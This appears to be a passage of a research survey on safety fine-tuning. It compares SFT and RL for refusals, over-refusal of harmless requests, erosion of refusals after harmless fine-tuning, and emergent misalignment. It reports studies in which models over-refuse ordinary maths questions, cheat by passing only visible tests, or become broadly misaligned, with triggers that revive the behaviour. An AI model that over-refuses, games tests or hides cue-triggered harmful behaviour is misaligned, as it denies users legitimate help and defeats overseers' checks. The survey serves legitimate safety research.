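| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 / 0.41 / 50.6 | 0.75 / 0.43 / 59.9 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 / 0.25 / 52.7 | 0.49 / 0.29 / 64.7 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 / 0.59 / 54.5 | 0.78 / 0.51 / 68.1 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 / 0.66 / 55.9 | 0.81 / 0.58 / 68.5 |

RL improved safety the most and did not lower average reasoning scores, so its advantage in reasoning did not come from a smaller safety gain. Jia and colleagues conclude that SFT often degrades reasoning, but in their results this depends mainly on the dataset. SFT on STAR-1 did not lower average reasoning scores either, and it trailed RL by only 1.4 and 0.4 points on the two models. (On GPQA alone, SFT on STAR-1 lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 1.7 points, and RL lowered Qwen3-8B's by 1.2.) *A Comprehensive Survey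 on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable sacrifice of general performance. The STAR-1 results, like those of Bai and colleagues' large models, are evidence that the sacrifice is not inevitable. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) counts only a fall in reasoning score as a tax, and by that definition these two models had none on average.

Neither comparison fully measures how much useful behaviour the models kept. AIR-Bench counts every refusal as a success, and mathematics problems don't test whether a model has begun to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous.

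### Refusing too much

Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is a failure of locality within safety training itself. Like a knowledge edit, the training should extend to other wordings of a harmful request without changing the answers to its harmless neighbours. The usual way to balance the two is a weighted sum,

$$L = w\,L_{\text{harmful}} + (1-w)\,L_{\text{harmless}},$$

where the first term trains refusals of harmful requests and the second trains ordinary answers to harmless ones.

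*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful training requests. When SFT teaches a model to refuse a request for how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents, the model may connect the refusal with filing cabinets, or with being asked to explain steps. To test this, the researchers rewrote the harmful training requests as harmless ones, such as how to get documents out of a cabinet legally. An "uncensored" version of Llama-3-8B refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests before safety training and all of them after SFT on refusals alone. Giving harmless examples 80% of the weight lowered the refusal rate only to 71.4%.

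Xue and colleagues therefore replaced the harmless examples, about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, with 248 that matched the harmful requests in this way. The table shows the percentages of harmless questions that the same model refused and of harmful requests in the SorryBench benchmark that it did not refuse. The borderline questions are harmless but sound dangerous.

| Training | Maths refused | Database questions refused | Borderline questions refused | Harmful requests not refused |
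|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.8 | 16.8 | 85.7 |
| SFT, general examples | 95.8 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 1.4 |
| SFT, matched examples | 1.0 | 5.4 | 59.2 | 8.0 |
| RL, general examples | 0.0 | 2.1 | 98.5 | 8.2 |
| RL, matched examples | 0.0 | 1.3 | 57.1 | 25.3 |

After SFT with general examples, the model refused nearly all the grade-school math problems. On a benchmark, this would look like a collapse in mathematical ability, even if the model could still solve every problem.

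With the same general examples, RL avoided those refusals but let more harmful requests through (8.2%, against 1.4% for SFT). With matched examples the difference was larger (25.3% against 8.0%). So in this experiment the gentler objective traded some safety for locality. A fairer comparison is between SFT with matched examples and RL with general ones, which let through almost the same share of harmful requests. RL refused slightly fewer mathematics and database questions, but it refused nearly all the borderline ones, compared with 59% for SFT. For borderline questions, the choice of harmless examples mattered more than the choice between SFT and RL.

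These rates come from a search for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so they are approximate. A nonsensical reply to a harmful request would count as a failure to refuse.

### A limit for every example

A weighted sum also treats easy and difficult examples alike. If one dangerous request still gets an answer, the developer can raise $w$, but this pushes harder on all the requests that the model already refuses. In July 2026, Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, proposed replacing the sum with separate limits. Training minimises the average KL(model || reference) on harmless prompts, where the reference is a helpful but unsafe model, subject to

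$$p(\text{refusal} \mid x) \ge \varepsilon_U \ \text{ for every harmful } x, \qquad p(\text{refusal} \mid x) \le \varepsilon_H \ \text{ for every harmless } x.$$

The second limit guards directly against over-refusal. A limit on the average would be weaker. If a model refuses three harmful requests with probabilities of 1, 1 and 0.7, the average is 0.9, even though the model answers the third request 30% of the time.

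To enforce the limits, the method gives each training example its own weight, which grows while the model violates that example's limit and shrinks once the model satisfies it. An example comfortably within its limit adds nothing to the gradient, whereas SFT would keep pushing the probability of its refusal towards 1. The objective therefore concentrates its updates on the difficult examples, which is almost the opposite of what a loss such as DFT does.

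Hounie and colleagues tested this on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. With separate limits, the model refused all the harmful test requests, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with an average limit or a rival method lowered the win rate by 9%. On another set of harmful requests, 96% of the model's replies with separate limits were harmless, at a KL divergence of 0.2 from the reference model. The best setting of the average limit in their main comparison reached 78% at a divergence of 5, and a fixed weight reached 71% at 1.9. Separate limits gave more safety with less change, but the tests of usefulness covered only general instructions, not mathematics or code.

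The researchers also tried a softer version, which lets the model exceed some limits but penalizes it for doing so. The divergence fell further, to 0.12 with one penalty and 0.087 with a smaller one, but the share of harmless replies also fell, to 77% and 60% respectively.

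## Does gentler fine-tuning on harmless data preserve safety behaviour?

Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless data can make it answer dangerous requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions and helpful answers, and its rate of harmful answers rose from under 1% to about 16%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate rose from under 6% to over 30%. Higher learning rates generally made the increase larger.

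Later experiments confirmed the effect on newer models. They also suggest that gentler training usually preserves more refusals, and that restraining only the behaviour connected with refusal can preserve most of them with only a small loss in performance on the new task. But few of these experiments compare a new method with SFT at a well-chosen learning rate. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) cut unsafe replies from 16% to about 5%, while maintaining task performance, by choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of steps more carefully.

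### Counting harmful answers

The usual measure, often called the attack success rate, is

$$\text{harmful-answer rate} = \frac{\text{replies judged unsafe}}{\text{harmful requests tested}}.$$

Researchers use different thresholds for classifying a reply as unsafe. Qi, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade each reply from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s as unsafe. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) also uses a scale from 1 to 5 but counts every reply that scores at least 3.

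Whether a model appears to have become safer can depend on the judge. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested a model before and after RL on programming problems. Under one judge, its average harm score fell from 1.45 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, but under another, its share of harmful replies rose slightly, from 14.3% to 14.9%. Harm rates also depend on the test questions. With the same judge, the reasoning model s1.1-32B gave harmful replies to 50% of one set of requests and 20% of another. Comparing rates before and after training within one experiment is therefore more reliable than comparing them across papers.

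### One hundred harmless examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on small samples of Alpaca and used GPT-4o mini as the judge. They compared ordinary SFT against LoRA and against ASAM, a variant of sharpness-aware minimisation. Each cell of the table gives the harmful-answer rate, then the MMLU score, both in percent.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, 100 examples | Llama-3.1-8B, 5,000 examples | Qwen2.5-7B, 100 examples | Qwen2.5-7B, 5,000 examples |
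|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 / 68.6 | 6.2 / 68.6 | 7.3 / 74.3 | 7.3 / 74.3 |
| SFT | 75.4 / 55.0 | 71.2 / 28.0 | 63.6 / 69.7 | 57.9 / 50.6 |
| ASAM | 63.3 / 59.6 | 68.5 / 35.9 | 32.7 / 73.3 | 60.3 / 61.9 |
| LoRA | 2.4 / 68.2 | 44.8 / 65.3 | 4.5 / 74.2 | 9.1 / 71.7 |

After SFT on 100 harmless examples, both models answered most of the harmful requests. LoRA prevented this at first, but largely failed to protect the Llama model when the training set grew to 5,000 examples. ASAM helped less. Extra safety training beforehand didn't prevent the loss. Guo and colleagues trained one version of the Llama model on 10,000 additional safety examples, which reduced its harmful-answer rate to zero, but SFT on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it to 59.6%.

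The SFT runs were far from gentle, though. They used a learning rate of 0.00005, the same as Joshi and colleagues' more destructive tool-use run, and made five passes through the data. With 5,000 examples, the Llama model's MMLU score fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing. A loss of 13.6 points on MMLU after 100 examples is also large, although Guo and colleagues describe the damage to general abilities as comparatively mild. They didn't measure how well each method learned to follow the Alpaca instructions, so LoRA may have protected refusals partly by learning less.

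The experiment does rule out the simple remedy of leaving out harmless examples whose gradients conflict with safety, a minority that earlier researchers had blamed for the damage. Guo and colleagues used one of the earlier ranking methods to select the 100 examples with the least conflict, but most of the damage remained. The Llama model still gave harmful answers to 52.7% of the requests, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples.

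### The first few words of a refusal

Qi, Panda and colleagues offered an explanation for this fragility in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). They compared safety-trained models with their pretrained versions and found that their predictions differed most over the first few tokens of answers to harmful requests. Once a reply begins with "I cannot", even a model without safety training tends to continue with a refusal. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by changing how an answer starts, and later fine-tuning can undo that effect by changing the start again.

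Guo and colleagues' results fit this explanation. After fine-tuning on Alpaca had damaged the Llama model with 10,000 extra safety examples, they made each of its replies begin with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". The harmful-answer rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1% without further training. For a version that had seen only 256 extra safety examples, it fell from 85.7% to 34.9%, so the opening words did not account for all of the damage.

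Zhang and colleagues argue that repetitive refusals are easy to overwrite because they are a narrow pattern with little connection to the meaning of the request. About half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information", while the most common five-word opening for ordinary requests appeared in about 1% of replies. A model also learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, within roughly 100 steps.

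Their remedy is to train on varied replies that explain why the particular request is harmful. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on harmless data after safety training. Its harmful-answer rate rose from 23.9% to 86.5% when the safety training used stock refusals, and from 10.5% to 70.1% when it used varied replies. The varied replies made the model safer both before and after the harmless fine-tuning, but the rate rose by almost as much. On Qwen2.5-7B, it rose slightly more with varied replies (29.9 points) than with stock refusals (25.6 points). Better safety training may therefore make a model safer initially without making that safety much more durable.

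### Restraining the opening tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues instead changed the objective of the later fine-tuning. Let $p_t$ be the model's current probability for the training token at position $t$, and $q_t$ the original model's probability for it. Their loss is

$$L = -\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log\frac{p_t}{q_t}\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Differentiating this gives the ordinary SFT push, $1-p_t$, multiplied by

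$$w_t = \frac{2}{1+(p_t/q_t)^{\beta_t}}.$$

At the first step the two models are identical, so the weight is 1 and the loss gives updates as strong as SFT's. If $\beta_t$ is close to zero, the weight stays near 1 and the method behaves like ordinary SFT. If $\beta_t$ is large, the weight falls towards zero soon after the token becomes more likely than it was originally. If the token becomes less likely, the weight rises towards 2, which helps restore its probability.

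Suppose training has raised a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.1. The weight is then 0.89 with $\beta_t = 0.1$ and 0.02 with $\beta_t = 2$. Qi, Panda and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. These settings restrain changes to the first five tokens of an answer and let the model learn the rest almost freely.

The restrained objective worked well where ordinary SFT did serious damage to safety. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations with SFT raised its harmful-answer rate from about 2% to 23%, while the restrained objective raised it only to 3%. Summary scores were similar, at about 52 out of 100 with SFT and 50 with the restrained objective. On the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K, SFT hardly affected safety, with a harmful-answer rate of about 3%. The restraint lowered that to 2%, but also reduced accuracy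 from about 42% to 37%. A fixed restraint can therefore reduce learning even when SFT does little harm to safety.

The objective also protects refusals only indirectly, because it compares the fine-tuned model with the original on the openings of harmless training answers and never on harmful requests. It helps if fine-tuning disturbs the openings of refusals by changing the openings of harmless answers, as seems to have happened with the summaries.

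### The geometry of refusal

Guo and colleagues used Fisher information to measure how sensitive refusals are to parameter changes in different directions. Across the network's weight matrices, the most sensitive direction in each accounted for 49% of the total sensitivity over the top 64 directions, compared with 27% for science questions. After the Alpaca training, sensitivity in part of the final layer rose 11-fold for refusals but 1.2-fold for science answers. They conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests, but that fine-tuning disrupts the late computation that turns recognition into refusal.

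Some of Guo and colleagues' evidence supports this well. When they decoded the model's intermediate states into words, refusal words still gained strength from layer to layer, but words that begin a compliant answer now gained more. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, only ten safety examples were needed to bring the harmful-answer rate back to zero, as one would expect if the underlying knowledge had survived. But they checked for side effects with multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests, which wouldn't reveal whether the repaired model had begun to refuse harmless requests.

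Another of their experiments gives little evidence about where in the network the damage began. They copied the safety-trained model's final-layer state into the damaged model at the point where it chooses its first word, which restored 97% of the preference for refusing. A model computes its next word directly from its final-layer state, so restoring that state was almost bound to work wherever the damage had begun.

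LoRA limits the rank of a change without regard to what the change affects. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, instead restrain the directions that matter for refusal. Before fine-tuning, they find a small set of directions in the model's internal activations that are associated with refusal. They then freeze the model's parameters and train small edits to its activations, using the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert P\delta \rVert^2,$$

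where $\delta$ is an edit and $P$ keeps only the part of it that lies along the refusal directions. If activations had two coordinates and refusal depended on the first, an edit of (3, 4) would cost $9\lambda$, and the 4 would be free.

The table compares this method, RefusalGuard, with LoRA on three kinds of harmless data. The first percentage in each cell is the harmful-answer rate, averaged over three safety tests, and the second is accuracy on the new task.

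| Model and training data | LoRA | RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 36.3 / 81.0 | 4.2 / 79.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 42.3 / 78.0 | 6.0 / 74.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical questions | 35.3 / 79.2 | 4.6 / 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general instructions | 37.0 / 82.7 | 5.1 / 80.4 |

RefusalGuard was 1.7 to 3.7 points less accurate but avoided most of the harmful answers. These comparisons don't include the same kind of activation editing without the penalty, so they can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of leaving the parameters frozen. They also omit the original models' task accuracy, so they don't show how much the models learned under either method. On GSM8K, exact match was higher than accuracy in every case, which is odd because Asif and Amiri describe exact match as the stricter measure.

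In a separate experiment on the Llama model, Asif and Amiri varied the penalty's strength. Without the penalty, the harmful-answer rate rose from 7% to 41%. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the rate was 12%, and the score for useful abilities was 0.9 points lower than without it. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the rate stayed at 7%, but the score was 3.2 points lower. This is better evidence that the penalty itself matters, although they don't state which training data they used in this experiment.

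### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Cho and colleagues asked whether RL preserves safety behaviour without any special protection. They studied RL on mathematics and programming tasks, where a program can check the answers, with a penalty of $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{original})$.

Their theory treats a reply as following one of several possible paths. For a given prompt, path $r$ has a probability $g(r)$ of earning the reward and a probability $s(r)$ of being safe. The best model under the RL objective multiplies the original probability of each path by $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. The change in safety then satisfies

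$$|\text{change in safety}| \le \frac{|\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)|}{\mathbb{E}[w]},$$

where the covariance and the average are taken over the original model's paths. Suppose two paths are equally likely, one always safe and the other safe 60% of the time, so that average safety is 80%. If their weights are 1 and 3, the covariance is −0.2 and the average weight is 2, and safety falls by 10 points to 70%. If success and safety are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

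That independence is an assumption, and without it the bound guarantees little. Cho and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.001 for their 32-billion-parameter model, so a path that always succeeds gets $e^{1000}$ times the weight of one that never does. The theory also describes an ideal model that can adjust its answers to each prompt separately. In a real network, training on mathematics changes parameters that also affect replies to harmful requests, and a KL penalty on mathematics prompts doesn't directly constrain those replies.

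The experiments are more persuasive. The table gives harmful-answer rates for models that started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on the largest set of requests and two smaller ones.

| Model | BeaverTails (1,000 requests) | Physical safety (100) | Q-Harm (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.9 | 16 | 10 |
| RL on mathematics | 15.7 | 14 | 12 |
| SFT, OpenThinker-32B | 27.5 | 35 | 33 |
| SFT, s1.1-32B | 50.3 | 29 | 45 |

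RL left the model much closer to its starting point than SFT did, but the rise on BeaverTails is too large to dismiss as noise. Cho and colleagues report that, across all their models and tests, RL lowered the harmful-answer rate by 3.2 points on average, while SFT raised it by 24.8. But RL's effect differed between starting models. Two of the six RL runs started from a mathematics model that answered 62.6% of the BeaverTails requests harmfully, and both lowered that rate considerably. In the other four, the BeaverTails rate rose by 0.6 to 5.8 points.

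The comparison also doesn't isolate the objective. Other developers had trained the two SFT models on long chains of reasoning from a stronger model, while the RL models wrote their own answers to a different set of problems. The SFT models may have become less safe because of the style or content of that reasoning. Testing the objective itself would require SFT and RL on the same problems, with equal gains.

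### Does safety fail first?

Chen and colleagues used the same problems for SFT and RL and included two safety tests in their measure of forgetting. They suggest that on-policy methods could help preserve safety behaviour, but they report only averages over all the old tasks, so we can't tell whether safety scores fell more than mathematics scores.

Joshi and colleagues report each ability separately. The table shows scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after SFT and after the on-policy method SDFT, each with the settings that best balanced gain and drop. Scores are percentages, and higher is better.

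| Training | Refusal | Jailbreak resistance | Instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 21.5 | 73.3 | 72.3 |
| Chemistry, SFT | 75.1 | 18.0 | 64.2 | 70.2 |
| Chemistry, SDFT | 73.0 | 13.4 | 57.7 | 70.2 |
| Tool use, SFT | 73.8 | 17.6 | 65.8 | 69.4 |
| Tool use, SDFT | 74.3 | 15.8 | 60.6 | 71.0 |
| Bar exam, SFT | 65.2 | 10.7 | 50.4 | 52.9 |
| Bar exam, SDFT | 70.9 | 11.8 | 50.0 | 70.0 |

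In every run, refusal of plainly harmful requests fell by fewer points than instruction following. Resistance to jailbreaks was proportionally more fragile, and training on the bar exam roughly halved it. Because this resistance was weak to begin with, its loss barely changes an average over nine abilities.

On-policy training didn't reliably protect safety either. When trained on chemistry, the model lost 8.1 points of jailbreak resistance with SDFT and 3.6 with SFT, although it also learned slightly more with SDFT. The 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, losing 13.8 points with SDFT and 7.9 with SFT. So if RL does preserve safety better than SFT, sampling answers from the model probably isn't the only reason.

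These losses are modest compared with what Guo and colleagues found for the same Qwen model, whose harmful-answer rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6% while its MMLU score fell by less than five points. The learning rate alone can't explain the difference, since Joshi and colleagues' SFT run on the bar exam used the same rate of 0.00005 and many more updates. The two groups used different safety tests and judges, which may explain some of it. The training data probably matter too. Alpaca teaches a model to begin a helpful answer to almost any request, whereas the bar exam data teach it to reason about legal questions and choose an option. If refusal depends heavily on the first few words of an answer, training on general instructions could damage it more than training on a narrow subject, even when every example is harmless.

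## What happens when the training data teach harmful behaviour?

Harmless training data can weaken refusals as a side effect, but sometimes the data themselves contain harmful behaviour, such as medical answers with dangerous mistakes. The model may learn to give bad medical advice and may also start to behave badly on other subjects. Good locality can prevent this spread, but even a perfectly local method would teach the model to give dangerous medical advice while leaving its other behaviour unchanged.

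### From insecure code to other subjects

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that harmful behaviour learned on one task can spread to others. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't mention the flaws. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It differs from a loss of refusals because the model gives harmful answers to harmless questions, such as how to make a quick buck.

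The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that it was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on the 48 questions they had registered in advance. One control paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither caused broad misalignment on the standard questions, so the effect depended on the context of the insecure code as well as the code itself.

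OpenAI researchers soon found the effect in other settings. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. The incorrect advice produced broad misalignment in every subject, while correct advice did not. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was about as susceptible, which is difficult to reconcile with the view in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that narrow fine-tuning simply erodes earlier safety training. RL that rewarded inaccurate answers also made a reasoning model broadly misaligned, so using on-policy data does not prevent misalignment if the reward favours harmful answers.

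The effect is less reliable in other models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned with both random seeds. Training on bad medical advice had the effect in all 12. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reported that models trained on medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to 27–35% of prompts on other subjects.

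A single rate also doesn't show what kind of harm the model does. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with almost the same rate on the original eight questions could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no broad misalignment, so training on those subjects alone can't explain the effect.

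### Why the general solution is easier to learn

Soligo, Turner and colleagues showed that a model trained on bad medical advice can learn to be harmful only about medicine, but that ordinary training doesn't find this narrow solution. To obtain it, they had to add a KL penalty that kept the model's answers on other subjects close to the original model's. The general solution, in which the model is harmful on other subjects too, reached a lower loss. According to the summary in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), it also needed a smaller change to the parameters and was more stable. When the narrow model was trained a little further without the penalty, its misbehaviour spread to other subjects.

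A small example shows how this could happen. Let the shift towards harmful answers be

$$s = a + b\,m,$$

where $m$ is 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others. The parameter $a$ changes the model's behaviour everywhere, and $b$ changes it only in medicine. On medical training data, the loss depends only on $a+b$, so both parameters get the same gradient and rise together from zero. A shift of 4 then comes from $a=b=2$, a parameter change of length $\sqrt{2^2+2^2} \approx 2.8$, which also shifts every other subject by 2. The narrow solution, $a=0$ and $b=4$, needs a change of length 4.

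A penalty on changing answers about other subjects keeps $a$ near zero. If the penalty is removed, further medical training again raises $a$ and $b$ equally. With a change of length 2.8, the narrow solution would shift the medical answers by only 2.8, whereas raising $a$ and $b$ equally would shift them by 4. In this sense a local change fits the data less efficiently, and the experiments by Soligo, Turner and colleagues are direct evidence of this in language models. They also show that developers can still train a narrow model by using the penalty.

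The example also suggests why stopping early can help without a penalty. Suppose the model gives harmful answers on a subject once the shift there exceeds 3. At $a=b=2$, it gives harmful answers only about medicine. If training continues to $a=b=4$, the shift on other subjects reaches 4, and the model gives harmful answers about those too.

Schreiber and Goldstein saw this order of events with insecure code. Seven of their runs on open models ended in broad misalignment. In five of these, an earlier checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the task without a statistically significant loss of alignment. For GPT-4o, where they had no access to checkpoints, they cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This kept 97.7% of the task performance and removed 76.5% of the misalignment.

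When models were trained on bad medical advice, however, broad misalignment appeared once they had learned about 39% of the task on average, and no checkpoint kept 90% of the task without it. Many of the test questions were about safety and harm, so they partly measured what the training had taught.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports a less encouraging result. It tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one subject, and none improved alignment outside that subject while keeping training loss similar or lower. The two results are compatible because training loss can keep falling after a model has learned the skill. Stopping early means the model fits the data less closely, but it may reduce task performance only slightly.

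### Four defences and their costs

Kaczér and colleagues looked for defences that a company offering fine-tuning could apply to its customers' training runs. The simplest was a KL penalty computed on the customer's own data. Another mixed in ordinary helpful conversations, equal to 5% of the training set. They chose the conversations either at random or by selecting those whose answers were much less probable under already-misaligned models than under the aligned model.

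The other two defences push the model towards bad behaviour during training. Preventive steering uses a persona vector, the average difference between a model's internal activations when it answers under an "evil" prompt and under a "helpful" one. During training, the method adds a multiple of this vector to the activations,

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha e,$$

where $h$ is the activation at one layer, $e$ the persona vector and $\alpha$ the strength. Because the added vector already moves the model towards the trait, training has less reason to change the parameters in that direction. The developer removes the vector afterwards.

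Inoculation prompting does something similar by adding an instruction, such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant", to each training prompt. The developer removes the instruction after training. The instruction makes harmful answers more probable, so training pushes less towards them. If it raises a training token's probability from 0.01 to 0.6, the upward push from the SFT loss falls from 0.99 to 0.4. DFT also pushes less on improbable tokens, but inoculation prompting is meant to reduce the push only on tokens that express the unwanted trait.

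The table gives percentages, all for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct except in the last column. The two harm columns are averages over four datasets (insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice). The next two columns show accuracy on legitimate tasks, namely algebra with the operators' meanings swapped and questions in Faroese. The last column shows a smaller Qwen model's accuracy after RL on school mathematics.

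| Training | Harm, other subjects | Harm, trained subject | Swapped operators | Faroese | Maths (RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 66.3 |
| No defence | 18.8 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 0.3 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| Preventive steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 35.3 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 34.6 | 35.6 | 43.0 | 91.0 |
| Random safe data | 2.2 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 40.9 | 91.3 |
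| Selected safe data | 1.0 | 36.3 | 35.7 | 40.3 | – |

The KL penalty stopped most of the spread but also prevented the model from learning the swapped operators. It did no harm in Faroese, a language in which the original model couldn't answer questions at all. A likely reason for the difference is that the original model was confident about what a plus sign means, and the penalty is largest where training has to overturn a confident prediction.

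Preventive steering limited the spread best, but with RL it left the model worse at mathematics than before training. At a fifth of the steering strength, the model still did not improve, with an accuracy of 66.0%.

Selected safe data had the best locality relative to its drawbacks, and the model still gave harmful advice in the trained subject as often as with no defence. Kaczér and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a customer can have a legitimate reason to train a narrow misbehaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein give the example of a model that produces wrong medical advice to test medical students. The same result would be a serious failure for a clinic that hadn't noticed the errors in its data.

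Each harm score comes from a single run, and Kaczér and colleagues developed the selection method themselves. They used one learning rate for SFT, 0.0001, so the table doesn't show how much a lower rate would have achieved. On a 32-billion-parameter model, inoculation reduced harm on other subjects from about 30% to 4.5%, a much larger reduction than on the smaller model.

### Steering can block harmless lessons too

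*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, April 2026) measured how selective the last two defences are by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on "evil" answers written entirely in capital letters. A selective defence would let the model learn to write in capitals but not to be evil. Without a defence, the model wrote 99% of its text in capitals and scored 92 out of 100 for evil. Preventive steering lowered these figures to 51% and 38, and inoculation lowered them to 55% and 32. Both methods therefore reduced the harmless habit by about half and the harmful one by roughly three fifths. Stronger settings stopped nearly all the evil, but they also stopped the capitals.

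The two methods have different effects. When the model already had the trait from earlier training, steering lowered its evil score by 61 points compared with undefended training on the same data, while the study's standard inoculation set-up lowered it by less than one point. Steering reversed the gradient along the persona vector, so training pushed the model away from evil, whereas inoculation only brought that gradient close to zero.

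*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested preventive steering on flattery and hallucination (the invention of facts). MMLU scores varied by no more than 2.1 points within any series of steering strengths. But steering against hallucination changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. On Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, while the hallucination score stayed above 70. Steering against flattery raised that share on the Llama model from 8.2% to 11.9%. These are single runs, and the safety benchmarks often conflicted, but the results show that a good MMLU score doesn't establish locality.

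The direction of steering also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering away from the bad persona during training raised broad misalignment from 24% to 51%. They attribute this to training compensating for the steering by moving the parameters towards the persona.

### When the harm waits for a cue

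Two groups published papers on inoculation prompting in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that telling the model during training that it was malicious greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. The models still learned the narrow behaviours, such as writing insecure code. Prompts irrelevant to the behaviour didn't help.

In another paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) measured useful skills as well as the unwanted behaviour. They trained a Qwen model entirely on programs that cheated by passing only the visible test. With two of four inoculation prompts, the trained model solved more problems properly than the original model did. Inoculating clean data caused no significant loss on the target tasks, but on one dataset it made the model worse at following instructions. The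 method also requires developers to know which behaviour to inoculate against, and it made two of six models more willing to misbehave on request.

Dubiński and colleagues found a more serious problem when they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious. Without that instruction, the model seemed mostly safe, but some harmless instructions, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", brought the misalignment back. In a related experiment with false trivia answers, misalignment under the original inoculation prompt fell from about 22% to 12% when GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers instead of another model's. Training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not help in the same way. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tests a stratified form of inoculation. This form leaked less of the unwanted trait than the usual one in all 36 comparisons, though three of the differences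 could have been due to chance.

Mixing in safe data can hide misalignment in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string. Low misalignment rates on standard questions, such as the rates in the table above, therefore don't show that the misalignment is gone. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traces much of the disagreement about mixed-in data to the length of the test prompts.

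Repairing a model afterwards has similar limits. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues suppressed emergent misalignment with about 200 harmless examples, but Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that this rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions after training on 10,000 helpful conversations, but still gave 0.4% when the prompt resembled the code data, compared with none from the unmodified model.

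### Who chooses the objective

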